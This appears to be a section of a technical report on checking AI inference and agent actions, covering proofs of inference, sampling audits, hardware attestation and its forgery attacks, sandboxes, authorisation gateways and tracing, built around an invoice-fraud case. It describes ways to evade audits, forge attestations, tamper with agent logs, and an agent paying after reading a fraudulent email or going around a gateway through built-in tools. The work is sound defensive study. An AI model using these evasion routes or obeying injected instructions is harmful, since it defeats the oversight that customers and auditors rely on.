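An auditor can also sample within a single answer. The provider first commits to a record of the whole computation, called a *trace*, and then has to reveal the parts that the auditor picks. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this with Merkle trees:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
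2. For each answer, it also commits to every activation in the run.
3. The client sends a random number, which determines a path through the network from one output value back to the input, with one value in each layer.
4. For each value on the path, the provider opens the weights and activations that produced it.
5. The client recomputes those values and checks the Merkle proofs.

The researchers chose whole paths because checking one random value often failed to tell similar models apart. Such models differ little in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass.

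For Llama-2-7B, a provider using the path test needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a trace, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same computer. Checking the path test's proof took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. zkLLM gives a cryptographic guarantee, while the path test relies on the observation that models with different behaviour also have different activations.

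That held when the researchers compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 texts. They also tried to forge activations to fit a false answer, and every attempt failed across about 3.5 million tested paths. But if a provider alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, checking one path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. By the detection formula, a client would need to check about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary forgeries of language-model answers as an open problem.

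*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) mainly checks the layers where changes affect the answer most. It also checks random layers, because someone who could predict the choice could alter the unchecked ones. It commits to activations as a grid instead of a list, which makes the algebra faster. Fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with the values in a list and 0.125 seconds with them in a two-dimensional grid.

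With LLaMA2-13B, TensorCommitments added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to a 10-second answer, and the auditor needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. It detected 96% of the researchers' attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, which checks only the last layer and so can miss changes in earlier layers that barely affect it. TensorCommitments requires the auditor to have the published model. It also relies on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge openings.

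Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, combine sampling with full proofs. They divide a run into chunks, commit to the values at every boundary, and then prove that randomly chosen chunks are correct. They always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer. The table gives their measurements for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose run had 45 chunks to sample from.

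| Random chunks proved | Chance of covering one bad chunk | Time to commit and prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB |
| 2 | 4.4% | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB |
| 5 | 11.1% | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB |
| 10 | 22.2% | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB |
| 45 | 100% | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB |

The Llama-2-70B audit proved three random chunks out of 161, which gives a 1.9% chance of covering a single bad chunk. If the same fault recurred in every answer, an auditor would need 37 audits for an even chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance. One proof can cover twelve requests with about a sixth of the work of separate proofs, but the twelve share one sample of chunks, so they count as one audit. As with Sable, the proof covers an integer version of the model. The integer version of TinyLlama agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only about 85% of positions.

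### Trying again until the sample is clean

All these protocols fail if the provider can predict which parts the auditor will pick. Full proofs use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which would derive the sample from a hash of the provider's own commitments, but this doesn't solve the problem when the sample is small. The provider can fake a chunk, commit, and check whether the sample includes the fake. If it does, the provider can change the commitment slightly and try again. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. With their settings for the 70-billion-parameter model, a provider with one fake chunk would need an average of 1.02 attempts to keep it out of the sample.

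Lim and Yong's remedy is to have someone else supply the random number after the provider has committed. A registry also has to record exactly one commitment for each request, because otherwise the provider could submit several and later choose the luckiest. The parties also need a rule that counts refusing to answer an unfavourable challenge as a failure.

Taking more samples also works. Song does this in FlashProve-Next, which allows for a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is no more than 2⁶⁴ × (1 − s)ᵏ, and Song wants it to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If half the work is bad, s is 0.5 and the condition becomes

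2⁶⁴ × 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

so k must be at least 104. Song uses 105 samples in each of three pools, which cover blocks of computation and generated tokens. Guarding against smaller amounts of bad work takes many more samples:

| Smallest bad share covered | Samples in all three pools | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 615 | 2× |
| 20% | 981 | 3× |
| 10% | 2,073 | 7× |

### What a tolerance of one half lets through

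At the default setting, FlashProve-Next's detection guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation in a pool, weighted by cost, or at least half of the generated tokens are bad. Song acknowledges that a provider could keep every answer just below these limits and still be accepted.

The sampling should be stricter than this if a single bad sample makes a proof fail. A provider with 49% bad work would then need about 2¹⁰² attempts to pass, which is infeasible. But a provider with 10% bad work would need only about 64,000, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ that Song allows for.

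Small changes to the text are even harder to catch. Suppose the model wrote 2,000 tokens about the invoice, including its hidden reasoning, and the AI company then changed ten of them to alter the account number. A sample of 105 tokens would miss all ten about 59% of the time on the first attempt. Song explicitly excludes catching such small changes from the system's goals.

The default makes more sense against a provider that wants to save money. Sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad. In Song's measurements, quantizing the matrix products caused failures in blocks that account for 68% of the cost.

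But the share of failed checks can be much smaller than the share of work saved. Song found that a provider could skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so almost every check passed even though the provider had saved 38% of the computing. Song now also counts a block as bad if the few layers that feed into it contain bad work. Song estimates that a more elaborate version could still avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, and the guarantee does not cover it.

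### Two providers and a referee

*Refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, replaces sampling with a second provider. Both providers run the same request, and the client accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their computations differ:

1. Each provider commits to its state after every step.
2. The referee compares their states halfway through.
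3. If the states match, the first difference lies in the second half. Otherwise it lies in the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the remaining part until one step is left, then recomputes that step to see which provider got it wrong.

A dispute over a run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds to settle, and the referee has to compute only one step. Anchuri and colleagues give a version for neural networks, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum settle disputes in a similar way.

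The method can settle a dispute about a single answer, including one wrong digit, as long as one of the providers is honest. If both give the same wrong answer, the referee has no disagreement to examine. The client also pays for every answer twice. Both providers have to compute exactly the same numbers, or the referee may blame an honest provider for a harmless rounding difference. Deterministic serving therefore matters even more here than for a simple rerun.

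### Who has to hold what

The table lists what each method requires. "Full prompt" includes any hidden system prompt.

| Method | Who needs the weights? | Who needs the full prompt? | Who needs the seed? | Who else must be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor, if sampling is random | Nobody |
| Token-DiFR | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor, except at temperature zero | Nobody |
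| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Auditor | Auditor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Hidden extra tokens, from Pal and colleagues | Builder of the stored list | Customer | Nobody | Builder of the stored list |
| Random paths, from Anchuri and colleagues | Client sees the opened parts | Client | Nobody | Publisher of the model commitment |
| TensorCommitments | Auditor | Auditor | Nobody | Whoever ran the setup |
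| Sampled chunks, from Lim and Yong | Only the provider | Auditor | Nobody | Whoever ran the setup, and the source of the random number |
| Refereed delegation | Both providers | Both providers | Both providers, if sampling is random | One of the two providers |
| FlashProve-Next | Only the provider | Only the provider | Only the provider | Nobody by default |

The bookkeeping firm rents a closed model. It doesn't have the weights or the system prompt, and it probably doesn't have the seed, so it can't rerun the request or check fingerprints. It could hire a second provider only if the AI company had licensed another company to run the model. The path test would reveal some of the weights with every proof, which the AI company is unlikely to accept. Lim and Yong's auditor needs the whole prompt, though not the weights, and their prototype doesn't guarantee that its proofs keep the weights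 secret.

FlashProve-Next is the only method in the table that Song and the other researchers designed for this customer. The provider commits to its weights, system prompt and sampling rule, and the proof keeps all of them hidden. The system is still far from practical for large models. Proving one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time in a mode that needs less computation and uses 153 samples. That mode relies on an outside source for the random number, and Song has not yet finished proving that it hides everything it should.

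The other methods are more useful to people who already have access. Customers of open models can check their hosts, and providers can check their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Token-DiFR caught simulated sampling bugs, though its standard version missed the mildest one on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

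For a closed model, the AI company could give an independent auditor access to the weights and keep the prompt, reply and seed from each request. After the supplier complained, the auditor could run the March request through Token-DiFR. The clinic would have to trust the auditor's report. As with a full proof, the two companies would still have to agree on the prompt.

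## What can secure hardware attest about an AI computation?

An AI company could avoid computing a full proof by running its model on a processor that signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. The model would run at nearly full speed in its ordinary floating-point form, and its weights could stay secret. But the clinic would have to trust the processor's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

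### How attestation works

On servers, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run many of them under a control program called the *hypervisor*. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything inside the virtual machines. With Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. AMD's SEV-SNP serves the same purpose.

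Encryption keeps the host out, but an outsider also needs to know what is running inside. Suppose the AI company runs its model-serving software in a confidential virtual machine. Attestation then works roughly as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting value is the *measurement*.
2. The processor puts the measurement in a report, together with details such as its firmware version and whether debugging is on.
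3. It signs the report with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. A verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with the published value for the software.

The verifier also has to reject machines with debugging on, because debugging lets the host read the protected memory.

### A receipt for one answer

The AI company's software may have started weeks before the invoice arrived, so its attestation contains nothing about the invoice. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record for each answer. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and the current version expires on 6 January 2027.

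The software inside the TEE produces the receipt, which is usually smaller than one kilobyte:

1. When the software starts, it generates a signing key inside the protected memory.
2. It gives the public half of the key, or a hash that covers it, to the hardware, which includes that value in the signed attestation.
3. After answering a request, it hashes the request and the response.
4. It adds a hash of the model's files, the time, the software measurements and a hash of the attestation, and signs everything with its key.

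Step 2 ties the receipt to the hardware. Without this step, an attacker who stole the signing key could pair the key with an attestation from another machine, and a verifier who checked only the signature would not notice.

If the AI company had sent a receipt with its March reply and the bookkeeping firm had changed the account number in its copy, the copy would no longer have matched the response hash. An ordinary signature from the AI company would also have revealed the change. The attestation also gives evidence of where the reply came from, because it shows that a particular program signed it. If that program gives the AI company's staff no way to edit replies, they could not have inserted the number.

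A valid signature doesn't make every field in the receipt true. Tsyrulnikov classifies the fields by what an outsider can use to confirm them:

| Field | What can confirm it |
|---|---|
| Model hash | A trusted reference hash of the model's files |
| Request and response hashes | Copies of the request and response |
| Random value from the customer | The customer's own record of that value |
| Software measurements and attestation hash | The full attestation, once a verifier has checked it |
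| Time, model name, sequence number | Nothing outside the receipt |

A matching model hash identifies a set of files, but the software might compress the weights after loading them, or report the hash of one model while running another. The verifier has to know that the measured program hashes the files it actually uses. The request hash covers whatever bytes the program treats as the request, which might not include a system prompt added later. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls as candidates for a future version.

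The time in a receipt comes from the machine's own clock. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the two platforms the draft covers, the host sets that clock. The firm could check that a receipt was fresh by sending a random value with its request and looking for that value in the receipt. The clinic would learn less from this check, because it didn't choose the value. The receipts also can't show that none are missing, since compromised software can give them any numbers.

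The demonstration by Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, performs the full check from receipt to hardware only on Nitro. On Intel TDX, the receipt refers to an attestation made at start-up, while a separate attestation covers the signing key. Under the draft's rules, such a receipt cannot prove that the answer came from a TEE. The format also leaves out GPUs, where most of a large model's computation runs, so a verifier has to check the GPU's attestation separately.

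### Loaded software and honest behaviour

A measurement establishes that a certain program started, but not that the program does what its maker claims. SWE-agent, the harness that left some tool calls out of its records, would also omit them inside a TEE, and its attestation would still be valid.

To learn what a measured program does, an auditor has to connect the measurement to source code that people can read. This is difficult because compilers often put dates and folder names into the files they produce, so two engineers who compile the same source can get different files and therefore different hashes. A *reproducible build* removes these differences by fixing the compiler version, the dates, the order of files and anything else that affects the output. The auditor can then read the source, compile it independently, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the attestation.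 Without a reproducible build, the auditor must either trust the company's claim that the program came from that source or study the machine code directly.

The auditor may still miss a bug or a well-hidden back door. The launch measurement does not change if an intruder exploits a flaw after start-up, and it may not cover settings that the program loads later. On TDX, Tsyrulnikov's format makes the values that identify the application optional, so a careless verifier could approve a machine without learning which application it ran.

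### What Anthropic, Apple and Nvidia have described

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on keeping prompts and model weights encrypted except while a server processes them. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader decrypts the data, sends it to the AI chip and encrypts the results. The loader runs only code signed by Anthropic's build server, a rule meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed that code.

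A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a separate keyserver releases decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. Anthropic's design relies on its computing suppliers for physical security and a trustworthy hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. If Anthropic runs the keyserver, the check protects Anthropic but gives customers little independent evidence. Anthropic is also exploring keyservers run by other parties, which would be more useful to a customer like the clinic.

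Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple, the user's device checks the servers and encrypts a request only for those whose measured software appears in a public transparency log, so Apple cannot secretly give one user a different version. Apple also committed to publishing the software images so that researchers could compare them with the log. It has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to examine much of the system as machine code.

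Apple designed the system for privacy, and its servers are supposed to delete a request after answering it. To resolve a dispute over an old answer, someone would need to have kept the request and a signed response elsewhere.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to its GPUs. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU starts in a protected state and that the system encrypts the GPU's links to the main processor and to other GPUs. A customer can check one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

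### The cost on current GPUs

A TEE adds far less overhead than a full proof, usually reducing a GPU's throughput by a few per cent. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100, and the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, where the overhead was high for small inputs and batches.

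Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with protection on and off, on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, serving software as shipped | 35% to 39% |
| Four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training a model | 10% to 13% |

Communication causes most of the slowdown, while calculation on the GPU runs at almost the same speed as without protection. Each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the system has to encrypt it. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. With the commands bundled into one package, the step took only 4% longer. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them slows the system further, and bundling does not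 remove this delay.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, and they did not measure start-up or attestation time. But Chrapek and Copik at ETH Zurich also found a single-digit percentage loss in performance, on older hardware. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be the main objection to using a TEE for every answer.

### Attacks that forge attestations

The security of the hardware is a more serious problem. Server processors encrypt very large memories, and their makers left out some protections to make this fast. Researchers exploited two of these omissions with *interposers*, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module.

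Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so an eavesdropper can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. With equipment costing under $1,000, the researchers extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign attestations for software running with no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own.

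The memory encryption also lacks *freshness*, so the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest data or an older encrypted copy. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts that silently discards selected writes to memory. On Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The hardware then signed a report with the false measurement. This worked even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. *DDRop* shows that a TDX server does not detect replayed memory when the attacker can open the machine, although Asad and Grunseid list such detection among the protections of a TEE.

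Other attacks need no special access to the memory modules. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which interferes with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic as it starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it could forge attestations and succeeded every time. In *Mior* (2026), the attackers redirected the processor's start-up writes to a device they controlled, which left part of the memory protection switched off. They then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. They needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server, but AMD's design is supposed to protect against an attacker who controls both.

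*SKYFALL* describes a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from traces that a computation leaves in the processor. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine on an AMD chip. They did not forge an attestation, but a host would not need to if it could read a receipt-signing key this way, because it could sign false receipts with that key.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Assumption that failed | Forged attestations? |
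|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Host software and memory hardware | Encrypted memory reveals nothing useful | Yes, Intel |
| DDRop | Host software and, briefly, memory hardware | The processor reads current data | Yes, Intel |
| Fabricked | Host software | Memory traffic goes where it should during start-up | Yes, AMD |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Start-up writes reach the real memory | Yes, AMD |
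| Skyfall | Hypervisor | The processor clears a virtual machine's saved state from its cache after a failed start | No |

Another weakness, found by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, is that a customer can check a genuine TEE server and then unknowingly send data to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven methods tested for tying an attestation to a connection prevented this, and that the flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A signed receipt would help, because the second machine could not produce a valid one without the first machine's signing key.

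### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from the protection they promise. In a reply to two earlier interposer attacks, Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position in a later statement, *TEE.fail* (2025), and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the encryption with a software update. AMD also announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

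AMD has fixed flaws that a malicious host can exploit through software. It released its first updates for Mior and Skyfall on 12 August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, after which customers have to wait for their server maker's update. AMD's response doesn't depend strictly on whether an attack is physical or uses software, though. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for one physical attack as an extra precaution, while AMD's *SNPeek* placed a set of software side channels out of scope.

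A verifier needs to know which chip and firmware produced a receipt, and which flaws researchers have since found in them. A newly discovered attack could make a receipt much weaker evidence, even if nobody had used the attack against that machine. Tsyrulnikov's draft has no mechanism for revoking receipts from a compromised platform.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers can reasonably accept these limits if they trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. The limits are harder to accept for evidence in a dispute, because the party with access to the machine may be the one under suspicion. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

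If the AI company owns its data centre, its staff could install an interposer and forge a receipt for the March reply. The receipts would be good evidence against a customer who altered a reply, but much weaker evidence against the company itself. If the company rents servers from an independent cloud company, its staff normally control neither the hardware nor the hypervisor, so most of the attacks above would require the cloud company's help or a break-in.

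The clinic needs to tell these situations apart because a forger can use a key from any genuine chip, including one bought for the purpose. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular processors known to be in secure locations, so that a key taken from a chip elsewhere would be useless. Intel similarly says that a platform's owner can use its certificates to show which machines it controls. Neither method can rule out that someone inside the building has tampered with the machine.

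Someone who extracts a key in April can also sign a receipt dated March, because the software supplies the date. The clinic could prevent this by receiving each receipt on the day of the request, or by having an independent log timestamp it, as Tsyrulnikov suggests. Either step would rule out a receipt invented after the supplier complained, but not receipts that a provider had been forging all along to hide a cheaper model. To rule those out, the clinic would need a proof that does not depend on hardware, or a machine held by someone with no stake in the answer.

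## What evidence does a sandbox produce?

A sandbox protects a machine, and everything connected to it, from the program running on it, whereas a trusted execution environment protects the program from the machine's owner. The bookkeeping firm's agent reads emails from strangers, so the firm has good reason to restrict it even if nobody disputes a payment. If the firm leaves the agent only a few channels to the outside, the firm can also record what passes through each one.

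### What each kind of sandbox restricts

A program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network by making a *system call* to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes either limit these calls or change which kernel receives them.

| Type | How it restricts a program | What the host can record |
|---|---|---|
| Container, such as Docker | Gives the program its own view of files, processes and networks, on the host's kernel | Any system call, because the host's kernel handles them all |
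| System-call filter | Refuses certain calls, or limits the program to certain folders and network ports | Calls that the filter passes to a supervisor |
| Substitute kernel, such as gVisor | Answers the program's system calls itself | Any call it answers |
| Lightweight virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Gives the program a separate kernel and only the virtual devices the host provides | Traffic through those devices |
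| WebAssembly | Runs code that can call only the functions the host supplies | Each of those calls |

Containers provide the weakest separation, because a flaw in the shared kernel affects all of them. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host more strongly, but it can leave a less detailed record because the host can't log which programs run inside.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines two levels of filtering. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, such as which folders a program may read. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on the run, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through, for example by cutting off the network once an agent has finished installing software.

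### Two kinds of evidence from one run

Suppose the firm had run its agent in a virtual machine whose only exit was a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. Each morning the firm copied its supplier list into the virtual machine, but the agent had no connection to the accounting system that held the original. These invented records cover the disputed payment:

| Time | Written by | Record |
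|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sandbox | Allowed destinations: model, mailbox, bank |
| 09:12 | Mail server | Agent's account opens an email with new bank details |
| 09:14 | Proxy | Agent connects to the bank |
| 09:14 | Bank | Request to transfer €18,400 to the new account |

The mail server's entry is a *boundary record*, a record made at a point the agent has to pass through. It shows that the agent's account opened the fraudulent email before the payment, even if the firm's own log has no entry for that email. The mail server wrote the entry, so the harness could not have left it out. Proxies, tool gateways and system-call monitors can produce similar records.

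The 09:00 entry supports a claim about what the agent could not have done. Suppose the clinic suspects that the agent changed the supplier's entry in the accounting system. The agent could not have reached that system, because it wasn't on the list of allowed destinations. A log that merely showed no such change would prove little, since the harness might not have recorded it. In the earlier argument about two histories that leave the same log, a boundary record lets an auditor tell the histories apart, while a restriction makes one of them impossible.

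This negative claim holds only under certain conditions:

- Someone recorded the settings at the time, and they stayed in force throughout the run.
- The disputed run took place inside the sandbox.
- No other route existed. If the accounting system imported supplier details from the mailbox, for example, the agent could have changed the entry by sending an email.
- The sandbox enforced its settings correctly.

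### A virtual machine with no network card

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox designed to produce both kinds of evidence. Each job runs in a Firecracker virtual machine that has no network card. The agent can affect the outside world only through channels that the host controls, including network connections and a list of proposed file changes. A separate program that the agent cannot reach, called the signer, decides whether to allow each connection or file change and signs a record of the decision.

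The signed record begins with the sandbox's settings, including its list of allowed destinations. Passwords and access keys stay on the host, which inserts them only into requests to approved sites. If the system cannot save an essential record, it stops the job and notes the loss, so a reader does not mistake a missing record for an action that never happened.

In a demonstration, Ghosh ran seven commands that made 39 connections. The record contains 102 signed entries, including two refusals. In one, the system held a request to connect to a site that was not on the allowed list, then refused it because nobody approved it.

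The record covers only what crosses the boundary. If one command starts a script that runs a hundred others, the signer records one decision and whatever the script sends out. For most encrypted connections, the proxy can read the destination but not the content, so the agent could send confidential files to an approved site. Some approved sites fetch pages from other addresses on request, and an agent could use one to pass data to a site that isn't on the list. Ghosh writes that the only fix is a shorter list. A claim that the agent "could not have reached" a system must therefore account for what every allowed destination can do for the agent.

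A sandbox can also contain bugs. Automated tests of Tracekit Box with malformed input found nine, all since fixed. One could have let a secret reach an unapproved site while the record named only the approved one. A flaw discovered in April can undermine a claim that something did not happen in March, so the record should include the exact versions of the sandbox and its kernel. Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape.

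The clinic would also have to trust the firm's machine. In all the published Tracekit Box records, the signer ran under the same user account as the software that controls the sandbox, so any other program under that account could have forged entries. A valid record also cannot prove that the job ran in the sandbox, because the firm could have run the agent elsewhere and produced a clean record from a second, harmless run.

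### Protecting the record from both sides

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) combines a sandbox with secure hardware. The agent runs in one protected virtual machine, and its supervising software runs in another. The agent's machine has no network or storage of its own, so every file access and connection passes through the supervisor. The processor shields both machines from the host, and an attestation identifies the supervisor's software and its link to the agent's machine.

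The supervisor records a hash of each policy it loads, so an auditor can find the rules that applied to any decision. It logs the connections the agent requests and, separately, the ones that leave the machine. It also logs every file the agent creates, renames or deletes, but summarises reads and writes to save space. It sends copies of these records to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and a new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger confirms the record of that connection. An intruder who took over the supervisor could suppress records of other activity from at most the last few seconds before the takeover, but nobody could trust the records made afterwards.

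Airlock is a prototype for Arm processors with a security feature that no commercial chip had when the researchers tested the prototype. They exclude physical attacks from their threat model, though such attacks have defeated similar protections on Intel servers. They also point out that the record doesn't establish why an agent took a permitted action.

### Authorisation on a separate machine

A sandbox that allows connections to the bank still has to let the right payments through. In *off-host authorisation*, a gateway on a machine the agent cannot control decides whether each tool call may go ahead. Kodathala's aiAuthZ does this in four steps:

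1. The user's software adds an authentication tag to each message. The tag covers the user, the session, the message's hash, the time and a random value that the gateway accepts only once.
2. The gateway checks the tag and remembers who sent the latest valid message.
3. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the gateway that request and the message's identifier.
4. The gateway checks the user's role, the details of the request and any limit on how often the tool may run. It then allows or refuses the call and logs the reason.

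The agent cannot read or change the rules. Each logged decision links a tool call to a particular person's message, which is better evidence of authorisation than a confirmation in the agent's own log. But this link does not prove that the person approved the details. If the manager asked the agent to pay the week's invoices and the agent then read the fraudster's email, the transfer would still go through under her authority.

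Rules about the details of a call can help here. In a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped an attacker, including payments and password changes, because it allowed payments only to known recipients. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The same rule would have stopped the €18,400 transfer, but also payments to a supplier that really had changed banks, until someone updated the list. Neither of the two models tested completed an attack even without any defence in place, so the experiment doesn't show how much risk the gateway removes.

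In a broader test with 15 models, no attack succeeded once the gateway was in place. This result was nearly guaranteed because the rules denied the attacker every tool the attacks needed. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, not counting the time a request takes to reach another machine.

None of this works if the agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools without going through the gateway. His strongest remedy is to store passwords and access keys only on the gateway. If the bank accepted payments only with a key that the agent never held, the firm would have good evidence that the agent could not have paid anyone without a logged decision.

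### Agents compared with operating systems

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, the harness to the kernel, and the tools to system calls. A kernel enforces its limits no matter what a user does, but in many agents the harness and the tools run with the same privileges, so a tool can change things that only the harness should control.

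An operating system can restrict who writes to a log, or let programs add entries but not change old ones. However, most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues surveyed keep a plain text log that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The researchers tested four popular agents, mostly with their recommended settings, and were able to tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, but cannot protect the log this way because the log is in the same sandbox.

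Partial restrictions leave similar gaps. IronClaw runs some tools in WebAssembly and limits them to one workspace and a list of web addresses. These limits don't apply to tools on a separate tool server, so the list alone could not prove that the agent never contacted another address.

Pirch and colleagues used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record what each agent did to files and networks. They used these records, rather than the agents' own logs, to determine whether their attacks had worked. They reset the virtual machine before every test so that traces of one attack could not affect the next.

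### Giving meaning to a system-call trace

A system-call trace can show that an agent wrote to a file, but not whether the write was part of its task. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this the semantic gap. Their tool reads the model's messages just before encryption or just after decryption, and records system activity at the same time. It links an action to a message if a program started by the agent carried out the action, if the action followed the message within about half a second, or if both contain the same file name or address.

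These links can fail when an action is delayed. An agent can schedule a program to run in an hour, and the operating system will then start it as a separate process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it on to the files, programs and connections that the exchange affects. In two case studies, the labels connected a delayed action to the exchange that caused it. The researchers have not measured how often the method makes false links or misses real ones.

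Even a well-labelled trace ends at the edge of the computer, so only the bank's records could show whether the bank accepted the transfer.

### What isolation and tracing cost

Most of these overheads are small compared with the time a model call takes. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare system, puts that time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds and is also the source of the gVisor figures below.

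| Tool | Measured overhead |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 5 milliseconds to start, plus 0.035 milliseconds per network exchange when the supervisor handles it |
| Docker | About 44 times as long to start as Sandlock, and a database ran at 76% of normal speed |
| gVisor | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, and 20% to 40% on reading files in sequence |
| AgentSight | 0.4% to 4.9% longer to finish coding tasks, or 1.7% to 4.5% in Bao and colleagues' tests |
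| AgentLoupe | 4.5% to 8.0% longer to finish coding tasks |
| Airlock | Under 15% on file access and short network messages, but 51% to 70% less network capacity |

Wang and Zheng measured both Sandlock and Docker on one workstation. The tracing results are averages of three to five runs, and the model's response time varies between runs, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. The Airlock figures come from a development board that imitates the missing hardware. Ghosh did not measure the overhead of Tracekit Box.

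None of these delays would be noticeable for an agent that pays invoices. Start-up time matters more for a coding agent that opens a new sandbox for each of hundreds of short commands.

### Replaying a run

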